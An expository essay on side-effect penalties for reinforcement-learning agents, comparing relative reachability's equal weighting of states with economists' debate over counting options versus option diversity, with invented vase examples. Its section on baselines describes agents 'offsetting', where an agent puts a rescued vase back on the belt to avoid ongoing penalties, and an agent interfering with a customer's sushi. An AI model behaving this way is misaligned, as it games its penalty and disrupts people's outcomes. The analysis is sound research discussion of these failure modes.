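# Option Diversity versus Option Count in Reachability-Based Side-Effect Penalties

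## Side-effect penalties, reachable states and opportunity sets

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent disturbs its surroundings more than its task requires. One family of these penalties is based on reachability, meaning which states of the world the agent can still bring about. The more states an action puts out of reach, the larger the penalty. The best-known member of the family, relative reachability, gives every state the same weight. Some economists and philosophers likewise measured a person's freedom of choice by counting the person's options, while others objected that a count ignores how much the options differ.

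### Vases and omelettes

The usual example of a side effect is a broken vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. Such a robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could subtract points for that, but the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, also argues that explicit lists of safety constraints take a lot of labour to write and generalise badly. Researchers therefore want one general rule against side effects.

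Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. The word "unnecessary" is the most important part of this definition. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room could have gone around it, whereas a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible changes would treat the two robots alike, though most people would not.

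Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are bad on average, because the present state of a room or a city partly reflects what people want, and disrupting it tends to move it away from what they want. Many side effects are harmless, and the same paper grants that nobody needs to prevent one that everyone likes.

### The penalised reward

Researchers usually study the problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. They model the environment as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent observes the state and chooses an *action*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, and a *reward function* gives the agent a numerical reward.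 A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The do-nothing action, or "noop", has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

Within this model Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the following total reward at each step:

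$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the second is a penalty subtracted from that reward. The function $d$ measures how far $s_{t+1}$, the state that the agent's action led to, deviates from a *baseline* state $s'_{t+1}$. The scaling factor $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given deviation. According to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, most proposals in the literature fit this general form, and a designer can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale separately.

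To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the short path through the vase saves time worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50 points, and the penalty is 10 points for breaking either the vase or the eggs. The first robot then does better by walking around the vase, while the second still earns 40 points by cooking. A hard constraint against every action that makes the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette no matter how high its reward.

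The formula only weighs rewards against penalties and does not distinguish necessary effects from unnecessary ones, so the robot would break the vase if the short path were worth 20 points. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on $\beta$. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best results on a hidden score reflecting what the designer truly wanted. No such score exists outside the laboratory. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests the more practical procedure of starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

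### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it penalizes the agent for changes that other people and processes cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy environment, a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent this, although it earned no reward for doing so. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, it scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

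A second candidate is the *inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start. This baseline doesn't penalize the agent when the customer eats the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it creates a problem if the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can stop these penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

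To remove that incentive, Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed had the agent skipped only its last action. After the rescue, the vase will stay safely beside the belt if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent is penalized only once for each action and never for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for the same two reasons.

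A one-step comparison with the baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, its breaking has become the default outcome. Designers therefore simulate a run of do-nothing steps from the actual state and another from the baseline, and compare the two runs. Even then, the agent may still have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to do so. The paper therefore returns to running the do-nothing policy from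 the beginning of the episode.

Lindner and colleagues think that neither baseline is satisfactory, since putting the rescued vase back on the belt and closing the door are both offsetting, but only the first is a mistake. They add that doing nothing can be dangerous, as a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The choice of baseline therefore remains open, and it is largely independent of how options are counted, which is part of the deviation measure $d$.

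### Reachability

A deviation measure of the reachability type starts from a function that takes two states, $x$ and $y$, and expresses how easily the agent can get from the first to the second. Krakovna and colleagues define it in their 2018 paper as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $N_{\pi}(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach $y$ from $x$ when it follows $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability, above 0 and at most 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, used because the number of steps may depend on chance, and the maximum selects the best policy for reaching $y$. A state is always fully reachable from itself, with $R = 1$, because the agent needs zero steps.

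When $\gamma_r$ is below 1, reachability falls with distance. At 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, the formula gives a reachability of about 0.90 for a state the agent can reach with certainty in ten steps, and about 0.37 for one that takes a hundred. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. When $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to $y$. When chance plays no part, this *undiscounted* reachability is 1 if some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to $y$ and 0 if none does (Barnett, 2019, *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*).

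The undiscounted version does not penalize pushing a chair aside as long as the agent can push it back, while the discounted version gives a small penalty for the time this would take. Both versions give a large penalty for breaking a vase, because every state that contains the intact vase drops to a reachability of 0. The states with reachability above 0 form the agent's *reachable set*, which is every state it can still bring about from its current one.

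The simplest penalty of this type penalizes the agent according to how hard it has become to reach the baseline state. Its serious defect is that any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalized as heavily as breaking a hundred. Worse, once a robot has broken the eggs it needs for an omelette, the penalty gives it no further reason to be careful with the rest of the kitchen. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect".

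The defect also appeared in one of the 2018 experiments, in which a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a longer route pushes it to a place from which the agent can move it again. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting arrangement, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple penalty was therefore the same for both, and the agent took the short route under every baseline. With relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states rather than using a single state, the agent took the longer route. There was thus a good reason to include all the states, because a penalty should be larger for larger damage, and the number of lost states is one measure of the damage.

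### Why protect what remains reachable

The main argument for caring about states that nobody has asked for is that the designer does not know at first which objective will turn out to be right. Turner and colleagues picture reward design as a process with several rounds. The designer writes a reward function, the agent acts on it, the designer notices and corrects a mistake, and the agent acts on the new version. Many mistakes do little harm in this process. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designer can redirect it. But if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The machine can make many sorts of product, so breaking it interferes with many possible objectives, and the right one may well be among them.

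Krakovna and colleagues express the same idea through future tasks in their 2020 paper. A broken vase matters because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete an unknown next task, and they assume that every state is equally likely to be that task's goal. In deterministic environments, once they filter out tasks that would have been impossible anyway, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. This equivalence is useful because it shows that weighting states equally means assuming people are as likely to want any one state as any other.

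Some evidence suggests that a designer can protect the right objective without knowing what it is. Turner and colleagues tested a related penalty, *attainable utility*, which penalizes the agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. They drew these functions at random, so none carried any information about what the designer wanted, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. The tests took place in tiny grid worlds, so it would be rash to infer much about factories from them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and adds a way to adjust the penalty's strength as the agent operates.

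The argument's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. Krakovna points out that people may care about some effects that do not reduce future options. In a comment under Barnett's post, Turner notes that a thief who has stolen a television could easily give it back, but the owner may still be unable to make him. Reachability describes what the agent can do, so a penalty on lost reachability only indirectly protects people's ability to get the agent to do what they want.

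### The reachable set as an opportunity set

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), an economics survey of ways to compare sets of possibilities, uses the term *opportunity set* for a set of mutually exclusive options from which the agent chooses exactly one. The members of a committee are not an opportunity set because they all serve together, and the prizes in a lottery are not one because the prize is determined by chance.

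One reason the survey gives for valuing a larger set is uncertainty about the future. Suppose a person prefers $x$ to $y$ today but won't choose until later. By then her preferences may have changed, or $x$ may no longer be available, so it is natural for her to prefer having both options to having $x$ alone. The designer who protects reachable states is in much the same position, except that the uncertain preferences are those of the people the agent will serve.

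A reachable set is an opportunity set in this sense, because the world can be in only one state at a time and the agent's choice of policy determines which reachable state it steers towards. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, observes that economists also often treat options as complete descriptions of the state of the world. He objects that no single person chooses the whole state, since the outcome also depends on what others do. For example, a man who likes to walk in the forest at weekends still has that option after a new law lets his neighbours hunt there, but he may now stay at home for fear that they will shoot him. The same objection applies to robots. The reachability function partly answers it by using probabilities, which can include the behaviour of other people if the agent's model of them is right. In a world without chance or other actors, the correspondence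 between reachable sets and opportunity sets is exact, at least for undiscounted reachability.

What economists have learned about comparing opportunity sets therefore bears on penalties for lost states. The simplest way to compare two sets is to count their members, which economists call the *cardinality rule*. Barberà and colleagues report that many people find this rule too naive, partly because several similar alternatives may give a person less freedom than the same number of distinct ones.

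The complaint is more pressing for an AI agent, because the number of states depends on how finely someone describes the world. A description that records a paperclip's position to the nearest millimetre contains far more states than one that records only whether the paperclip is on the desk, even though the room is the same. Suppose one action makes a hundred states unreachable that differ only in where the paperclip lies, and another makes a single state unreachable that is unlike any that remain. Should the penalty for the first action be a hundred times as large as the penalty for the second?

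## Why simple axioms for freedom of choice end in counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the cardinality rule follows from three principles, each of which looks hard to reject. This gives economists a good reason to take the rule seriously, though many find it naive. Anyone who thinks that a red car and a blue car offer less choice than a car and a train has to give up at least one of the principles.

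### The three axioms

Pattanaik and Xu list conditions, called axioms, that a sensible ranking of opportunity sets should satisfy, and then work out which rankings satisfy them all. Let $X$ be a finite set of options, such as all the ways a person could travel to work. The opportunity sets $A$, $B$ and so on are the non-empty subsets of $X$. $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ offers at least as much freedom of choice as $B$, $A \succ B$ means that it offers more, and $A \sim B$ means that the two offer the same amount.

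The ranking must be reflexive, meaning that every set offers at least as much freedom as itself, and transitive, meaning that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. It need not compare every pair of sets. Ryan (2012) gives the three axioms in symbols in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of this literature.

*Indifference between no-choice situations* makes all sets with a single option equal:

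$$\{x\} \sim \{y\}$$

The idea is that a person with only one option has no choice, however good the option is. A prisoner who gets steak every evening has no more choice of dinner than one who gets porridge. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy (Cote, 2021), treats this axiom as practically certain.

*Strict monotonicity* requires that two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone:

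$$\{x, y\} \succ \{x\} \quad \text{whenever } x \neq y$$

This is a weak requirement, since it doesn't mention sets with more than two members.

*Independence* concerns what happens when two sets both gain the same new option $z$, which neither contained before:

$$A \succsim B \iff A \cup \{z\} \succsim B \cup \{z\}$$

In Cote's illustration, John has more freedom than Smith, and neither can skydive. If both get the chance to skydive, John still has more freedom. Because the condition holds in both directions, it preserves ties as well as strict rankings.

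### From the axioms to the count

According to the theorem, exactly one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it is the cardinality rule:

$$A \succsim B \iff \#A \geq \#B$$

Here $\#A$ is the number of options in $A$. The following proof adapts van Hees's proof of a closely related theorem in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004).

1. *Swapping one option for another changes nothing.* Take two sets that differ in a single option, $C \cup \{a\}$ and $C \cup \{b\}$. The first axiom gives $\{a\} \sim \{b\}$. Now add the members of $C$ to both sides, one at a time. By independence the two sides remain equal after each addition, so $C \cup \{a\} \sim C \cup \{b\}$.
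2. *Sets of the same size offer equal freedom.* If $A$ and $B$ are equally large, then $A$ has exactly as many options that $B$ lacks as $B$ has that $A$ lacks. Swap these one by one until $A$ has turned into $B$. No swap makes a difference, by step 1, so transitivity gives $A \sim B$.
3. *A new option always increases freedom.* Take any set $A$, one of its members $a$, and an option $x$ outside it. Strict monotonicity gives $\{a, x\} \succ \{a\}$. Add the other members of $A$ to both sides, one at a time. By independence the first side stays ahead, so $A \cup \{x\} \succ A$.
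4. *Larger sets offer more freedom.* If $A$ has more members than $B$, choose a part of $A$ that is exactly as large as $B$ and call it $A'$. Then $A' \sim B$ by step 2. Putting the remaining members of $A$ back one at a time gives $A \succ A'$ by step 3. Therefore $A \succ B$.

Steps 2 and 4 cover every possible pair of sets, so no ranking other than the cardinality rule can satisfy the axioms. The cardinality rule does satisfy them, because all single-option sets have one member, a two-option set has more members than a single-option set, and adding the same new option to two sets raises both counts by one.

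To see how much this proves, take a commuter who can choose between a train, a bicycle and a ferry. Three swaps turn these options into three colours of the same car:

$$\{\text{train, bicycle, ferry}\} \sim \{\text{blue car, bicycle, ferry}\} \sim \{\text{blue car, red car, ferry}\} \sim \{\text{blue car, red car, green car}\}$$

If a grey car is also available, the set of cars ranks higher by step 3. A commuter who can choose only the colour of her car is then ranked as having more freedom of choice than one with three different ways of travelling.

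Strict monotonicity is needed only to show that larger sets offer more freedom. Steps 1 and 2 don't use it, and they already establish that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Indifference and independence together therefore make the differences between options irrelevant. Without strict monotonicity, these two axioms would also allow a ranking on which all sets offer the same freedom, or one on which smaller sets offer more.

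The axioms also don't specify what counts as one option. Cote considers this an advantage, because a researcher can divide options as finely as the question requires. Someone comparing freedom of speech in two countries may care whether people can criticise the government, but not about every sentence they could use to do it. Under the cardinality rule, however, splitting one option into several can change who counts as freer, a problem similar to that of the paperclip's positions.

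### The train and the two cars

Pattanaik and Xu's own example, which van Hees retells, needs only the first step of the proof. One traveller can go only by train, and another only by blue car. Neither has a choice, so by the first axiom they have equal freedom. Now both also get the use of a red car. By independence they must still be equal:

$$\{\text{train, red car}\} \sim \{\text{blue car, red car}\}$$

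But the first traveller can now choose between two ways of travelling, while the second can choose only a colour. It seems obvious that the first has more freedom of choice.

An impossibility theorem shows that no ranking can satisfy all of a set of individually attractive conditions. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is not literally one, since the cardinality rule satisfies all three of their axioms. But van Hees reports that they found the rule so naive that they read their result as a sort of impossibility theorem and concluded that they had to give up at least one axiom. They blamed independence because it ignores the differences between options. A new option that is very unlike everything in $A$ but almost identical to something in $B$ should add more freedom to $A$ than to $B$.

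Giving up the first axiom instead would not solve the problem. Suppose someone says that a train offers more freedom than a blue car to begin with, so that the two travellers were never equal. An invented extension of the example shows why this fails. Besides the red car, let there be a second train that leaves a minute after the first. Most people would accept both of these rankings:

$$\{\text{train, red car}\} \succ \{\text{blue car, red car}\}$$

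$$\{\text{blue car, second train}\} \succ \{\text{train, second train}\}$$

By independence, removing the red car from both sides of the first line gives $\{\text{train}\} \succ \{\text{blue car}\}$, and removing the second train from both sides of the second line gives $\{\text{blue car}\} \succ \{\text{train}\}$. These contradict each other, and the argument uses neither of the other axioms. So independence is incompatible with the ordinary view of near-duplicates, however one ranks the single options.

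A measure therefore cannot deal with near-duplicates by giving each option a fixed weight and adding up the weights. Any such measure satisfies independence, because the second train adds the same amount whether the traveller already has a train or a car. To deal with near-duplicates, a measure has to make the amount an option adds depend on which other options are available.

Cote's skydiving example looks convincing partly because it leaves out what John and Smith can already do. If John can go paragliding and bungee jumping while Smith's only pastimes are chess and gardening, skydiving may well add more to Smith's freedom than to John's. If John had only slightly more freedom to begin with, Smith could end up with more than him.

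The economist Amartya Sen replied that ignoring people's preferences was a deeper fault than the independence axiom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves proposed in 2000 to count groups of similar options instead of single options.

### What counting assumes about distance

Van Hees keeps the axiomatic method but makes independence sensitive to how different the options are. He assumes a dissimilarity $d(x, y)$ between any two options, which is symmetric and is zero when the options are identical. He also assumes a distance $D(A, x)$ between a set and an option, which equals $d(a, x)$ when $a$ is the only member of $A$.

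His *restricted independence* axiom applies when two sets gain the same new option $x$. If the sets offered equal freedom before, the one from which $x$ is more distant now offers more:

$$\text{if } A \sim B, \text{ then } \; A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\} \iff D(A, x) \geq D(B, x)$$

If $A$ was ahead of $B$, the axiom requires $A$ to stay ahead as long as $x$ is at least as far from $A$ as from $B$. When $x$ is closer to $A$, the order may change, as it did for John and Smith.

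If all distances are equal, restricted independence and the first two axioms lead back to the cardinality rule. Van Hees also shows the reverse. If the cardinality rule satisfies restricted independence, then every pair of different options must be equally dissimilar. He calls the proof trivial, and it takes only a few lines. Take any three different options $x$, $y$ and $z$. By counting, $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ and $\{x, z\} \sim \{y, z\}$. Restricted independence allows the second tie only if $z$ is equally far from $x$ and $y$, so

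$$d(x, z) = d(y, z)$$

Every option is therefore equally far from all the others. For any four different options $x$, $y$, $v$ and $w$, $d(x, y) = d(v, y)$ because $y$ is equally far from $x$ and $v$, and $d(v, y) = d(v, w)$ because $v$ is equally far from $y$ and $w$. So $d(x, y) = d(v, w)$.

Suppose the distance between a train and any car is 10, and the distance between two cars of different colours is 1. Restricted independence then ranks the traveller with a train and a red car above the one with two cars. The cardinality rule ranks them equally, so it can agree with restricted independence only if the two distances are equal.

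This result makes the old complaint about counting precise, but counting commits a person to equal distances only if she also accepts that distance should affect the ranking. Someone who thinks dissimilarity has nothing to do with freedom can count a blue car and a red car as two options without believing that they differ as much as a car and a train. Van Hees assumes in his paper that diversity affects freedom, though he acknowledges that the philosopher Ian Carter rejects this. Even with that assumption, he finds that several natural ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set lead to contradictions.

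### Carter's case against diversity

In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) argues that economists tend to use "freedom" as short for "freedom of choice", and that separating the two solves the problems raised by Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. Someone who can walk along only one path has no choice of route but is still free to walk along it. Carter suggests that the distinction may also help settle whether similarity between options matters to freedom.

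According to Cote, part of Carter's complaint is that economists look only at what a person can do, whereas her freedom also depends on what others prevent her from doing. A castaway and a prisoner might each have a single option, but circumstances limit the castaway, while guards stop the prisoner from doing a hundred other things. On Carter's view it makes sense to call the prisoner less free. Cote points out that this conflicts with the first axiom, and considers the conflict a reason to reject such a measure rather than the axiom. But the conflict disappears if the axiom is only about freedom of choice, which neither the castaway nor the prisoner has.

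Carter begins his case against diversity by asking why anyone would want to measure freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, Carter (2021) answers that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning value apart from that of the particular things a person is free to do. Cote compares this to the value of money, which is useful only for what it can buy, though people want more of it before they know what they will buy. Cote explains that one of Carter's reasons for this view is uncertainty about future aims, which is also a reason to protect reachable states.

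If freedom is valuable in this way, it matters how much of it a person has overall. Carter argues that a measure of this amount must not depend on how good her options are. A measure that gives better options a higher score really measures the value of those options. We would then not need to talk about overall freedom, since we could say which particular freedoms are worth having. He therefore wants a *value-free* measure, one whose definition contains no ethically evaluative terms.

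This is a problem for diversity because people usually say that a new option adds to freedom only if it is *significantly* different from the old ones, and which differences are significant seems to depend on what people care about. Cote reports that Carter attributes this view to Sen and to the philosophers Richard Arneson and Charles Taylor. Carter thinks it reduces to the view that only particular, valuable freedoms matter.

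Carter still has to explain why the second car seems to add so little. He says in the interview that he doesn't exactly favour simple counting. He prefers to add up over sets of actions that nobody prevents the person from performing together. Cote describes the measure in Carter's book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), which begins with a ratio that the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed:

$$\frac{F}{F + U}$$

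$F$ is the number of actions that others leave a person free to perform, and $U$ is the number they prevent. Carter weights each action by the region of space and time that its foreseeable effects would occupy. To keep the number of actions finite, he divides space and time into small cells. When the effects of several actions would occupy the same region, he counts that region only once.

As an invented example, suppose each journey occupies 100 cells. The journeys by blue car and red car share 95 of them, because the cars would take the same road at the same time, while the train journey shares 20 with either. The two cars together cover 105 cells, and the train and the red car cover 180, so the measure gives the expected answer without referring to similarity. It also violates independence, since the red car adds 80 cells to the train's 100 but only 5 to the blue car's 100. Carter denies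 diversity an independent role, but his measure still differs from the cardinality rule.

### Objections to Carter's measure

Cote argues that physical overlap is a poor guide to how different two options are, because it can both overstate and understate the difference. In an Italian city where nearly every affordable restaurant serves pizza, the pizzerias may be far apart, so eating at one hardly overlaps with eating at another. In a more cosmopolitan city, a Thai restaurant and a Korean one may be next door. A measure based on overlap could then rate the Italian city as having more freedom, though it clearly has less variety. Overlap can also understate differences. A person sitting at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess, and these activities have little in common, but they all take place in the same chair and cause only tiny physical changes.

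A side-effect penalty based on physical extent would have the same fault. It would penalise a robot more for moving a sofa than for erasing the only copy of a company's records, because the records occupy a tiny part of a hard disk.

Cote also criticises the ratio because it gives two people the same maximum score of 1 if nobody prevents either from doing anything, even if one can do far more than the other. Steiner justifies the formula on the grounds that freedom should rise with the number of available actions and fall with the number of prevented ones. Cote points out that $F - U$ and $F/(1 + U)$ also satisfy these requirements and can rank people differently.

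These objections weaken Carter's particular measure more than his demand for a value-free one. In the interview, he accepts that his measure may need revision if it fails to match common-sense comparisons, but maintains that the case for a value-free measure would survive. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, still defends a non-evaluative conception of freedom against the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who combines the physical extent of actions with multipliers that reflect the value of particular freedoms.

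But Cote also finds a gap in the argument for excluding diversity. Carter's argument works against measures that reward *valuable* options, while the view he wants to refute concerns *dissimilar* ones. Cote suggests, for example, that two options are more dissimilar the more likely a given person is to prefer one to the other rather than be indifferent. By this definition, two options can be very dissimilar even if neither is worth having.

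This reply seems right. Cote's definition refers to facts about what people prefer and contains no ethical terms, so it is value-free in Carter's own sense. Carter could still reject the definition because he wants his measure to be compatible with Kantian theories of justice, which treat freedom as a relation between persons and regard their preferences as irrelevant to how much freedom they have. But that is a different reason from the one he gave for keeping value out, and people who don't share this approach to justice need not accept it.

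For someone designing a side-effect penalty, much of this dispute is about which measure should be called a measure of freedom. Carter agrees that measures based on the value of options can be useful, and objects only to calling them measures of freedom. The designer needs to know how much the robot's actions take away from the people who will later give it tasks, not how free the robot is.

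## How relative reachability counts states and what duplicates do to it

Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, weighting them equally. Under fairly ordinary conditions this amounts to counting lost states, so the penalty has the same trouble with near-duplicates as the cardinality rule.

### The formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of their paper on the subject, simply added up the losses over all states. In the revised version they divide the sum by the number of states, $|S|$:

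$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline, and $R$ is reachability, which lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by $|S|$ keeps the penalty between 0 and 1 however large the environment is and gives each state a weight of $1/|S|$.

Because of the maximum with 0, a state that the agent can reach more easily than from the baseline adds 0 to the sum, so gains never cancel losses. The paper explains why this matters with an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent may have as much overall control over its surroundings as before, so a penalty on the net change could be zero even though something is permanently lost.

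The paper's worked example has two vases, each whole or broken, so there are four states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks vase 1, it can no longer reach the two states in which vase 1 is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. If it then breaks vase 2, it has lost access to three states and the penalty is 3/4. If the baseline is instead a room where only vase 2 is broken, and the agent has broken only vase 1, the penalty is 1/4, because it counts the one state the agent can no longer reach and ignores the one it gained.

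### When the penalty is a count

Suppose that chance plays no part and that distance doesn't matter, so that $R$ is 1 for every state the agent can reach and 0 for every other. Suppose also that the agent could reach every state from the baseline. Then $R(s'_t; s)$ is always 1, and each state adds either 0 or 1 to the sum. If $A$ is the agent's current reachable set, the formula becomes

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - \frac{\#A}{|S|}$$

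The penalty therefore follows the cardinality rule, under which an action that leaves the agent with reachable set $A$ has a penalty no larger than an action that leaves it with $B$ if and only if $\#A \geq \#B$.

The ranking is the same even if some states cannot be reached from the baseline, as long as the agent cannot reach any of those states either. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment when the baseline is the starting state, because the agent could have reached from the start any state it can reach later. With an inaction baseline, it holds in any environment where nothing changes while the agent does nothing, such as an empty room. If the environment changes on its own, as one with conveyor belts and hungry customers does, the agent may be able to reach states that cannot be reached from the baseline. The size of its reachable set then no longer determines the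 penalty, though every lost state still counts equally.

Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom of choice seems right for a prisoner who is offered only one dinner. It seems less suitable for side-effect penalties. A robot that leaves a house permanently in one tidy state and a robot that leaves it permanently as a heap of ash both lose $|S| - 1$ states, so the formula gives them the same penalty, although the people who live there would not consider the outcomes equal.

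Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest that a designer could add a weight for each state. For large environments, they also define a variant that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. This makes credit for each target easier to earn, but the sum still gives every target equal weight.

### What the experiments tested

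Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small environments where an agent moves one square at a time. Their agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and updates the estimates by trial and error.

In the Box environment, a box blocks the agent's way. In the first version of the paper, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. A score hidden from the agent also subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner. The short route earns the agent 45 points but has a hidden score of 35, while the longer route scores 43 on both. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route for scaling factors between 0.05 and 2. Two rival penalties failed at every scaling factor: one measured how far the agent and the box were from their baseline positions, and the other measured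 whether the agent could get back to the start. These results are averages over five runs.

For the revised version, the researchers did 20 runs with different random seeds and picked the scaling factor for each penalty by its hidden score. Plain unreachability, which measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline, scored 0 on Box. Relative reachability came close to the best possible score.

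In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna explains that Box tests for degrees of irreversibility. A box next to a wall can be moved in fewer directions, and a box in a corner can't be moved at all. A count of states reflects this difference, because an agent with a cornered box can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

This is a real advantage over plain unreachability, but Box is a weak test of how a measure counts states. A state in Box records where the agent is and where the box is. The agent can be in roughly the same number of places wherever the box is, so no outcome has many more near-duplicate states than another. A measure that gave near-duplicates less weight would very likely choose the same route. Krakovna says in the interview that attainable utility, which doesn't count states, also passes the test.

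The experiments were also easy in other ways. The researchers computed the penalties in the first version with full knowledge of the environment, and there was only one object to protect. In 2021 Krakovna told AXRP that SafeLife, a more elaborate set of grid environments, was the most complex setting in which anyone had tried such penalties. Even basic tests in a realistic room, such as whether a robot will walk round a vase, were still missing.

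### One vase and 98 heaps of shards

An invented environment with 100 states shows what happens when one outcome has many near-duplicates. In one state, a vase stands free on a table. In another, it is permanently locked inside an unbreakable glass case. In the other 98, it is broken, with the shards arranged differently in each. The robot can sweep the shards from any arrangement into any other, but it can't mend the vase or open the case. The vase is free in both the starting state and the baseline state, so the robot can reach all 100 states from either.

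If the robot breaks the vase, it can still reach the 98 heaps of shards. It has lost two states, the free vase and the sealed one, so the penalty is 2/100, or 0.02. If the robot seals the vase in the case, it can reach only the state it is in. It has lost the other 99 states, so the penalty is 0.99.

The penalty for sealing the vase is therefore almost fifty times the penalty for smashing it. The owner would probably consider smashing worse, because she can still look at a sealed vase, even though she can no longer put flowers in it, while shards are no use for either purpose. The formula penalizes sealing more because a sealed vase can never become a heap of shards, and each of the 98 unreachable heaps adds 0.01 to the penalty.

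The number 98 has no special significance. With $m$ arrangements of shards there are $m + 2$ states, and the penalties are $2/(m+2)$ for breaking the vase and $(m+1)/(m+2)$ for sealing it:

| Arrangements of shards | Penalty for breaking | Penalty for sealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 9,998 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |

The room and the robot are the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how precisely someone has described the shards. If the description is precise enough, the penalty for breaking the vase falls to nearly zero.

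The error also tends to go in one direction. There are far more ways for a vase to be broken than whole, and the same is true of a filing cabinet, a watch or a city, so a more detailed description will usually add more damaged states than intact ones. Counting states then makes the penalty too small for causing damage and too large for permanently preventing it. For example, a robot that permanently defused an old bomb would be penalized for losing access to every state in which the bomb had reduced the house to rubble, with each arrangement of the rubble counted separately.

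### Even and uneven duplication

Some duplicates do no harm. Suppose the room also contains a paperclip that can lie in any of a hundred places, and the robot can always move it from one to another. Each of the original 100 states becomes 100 states, for a total of 10,000. Breaking the vase loses 200 of them and sealing it loses 9,900, so the penalties are still 0.02 and 0.99, because the paperclip multiplies the lost states and the total by the same number.

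To put this generally, sort the states into kinds, such as "vase free", "vase sealed" and "vase broken", so that the states within a kind differ in nothing that matters. Let $m_j$ be the number of states of kind $j$. If an action makes a set $K$ of kinds unreachable and leaves the others alone, its penalty is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{j \in K} m_j}{\sum_{j} m_j}$$

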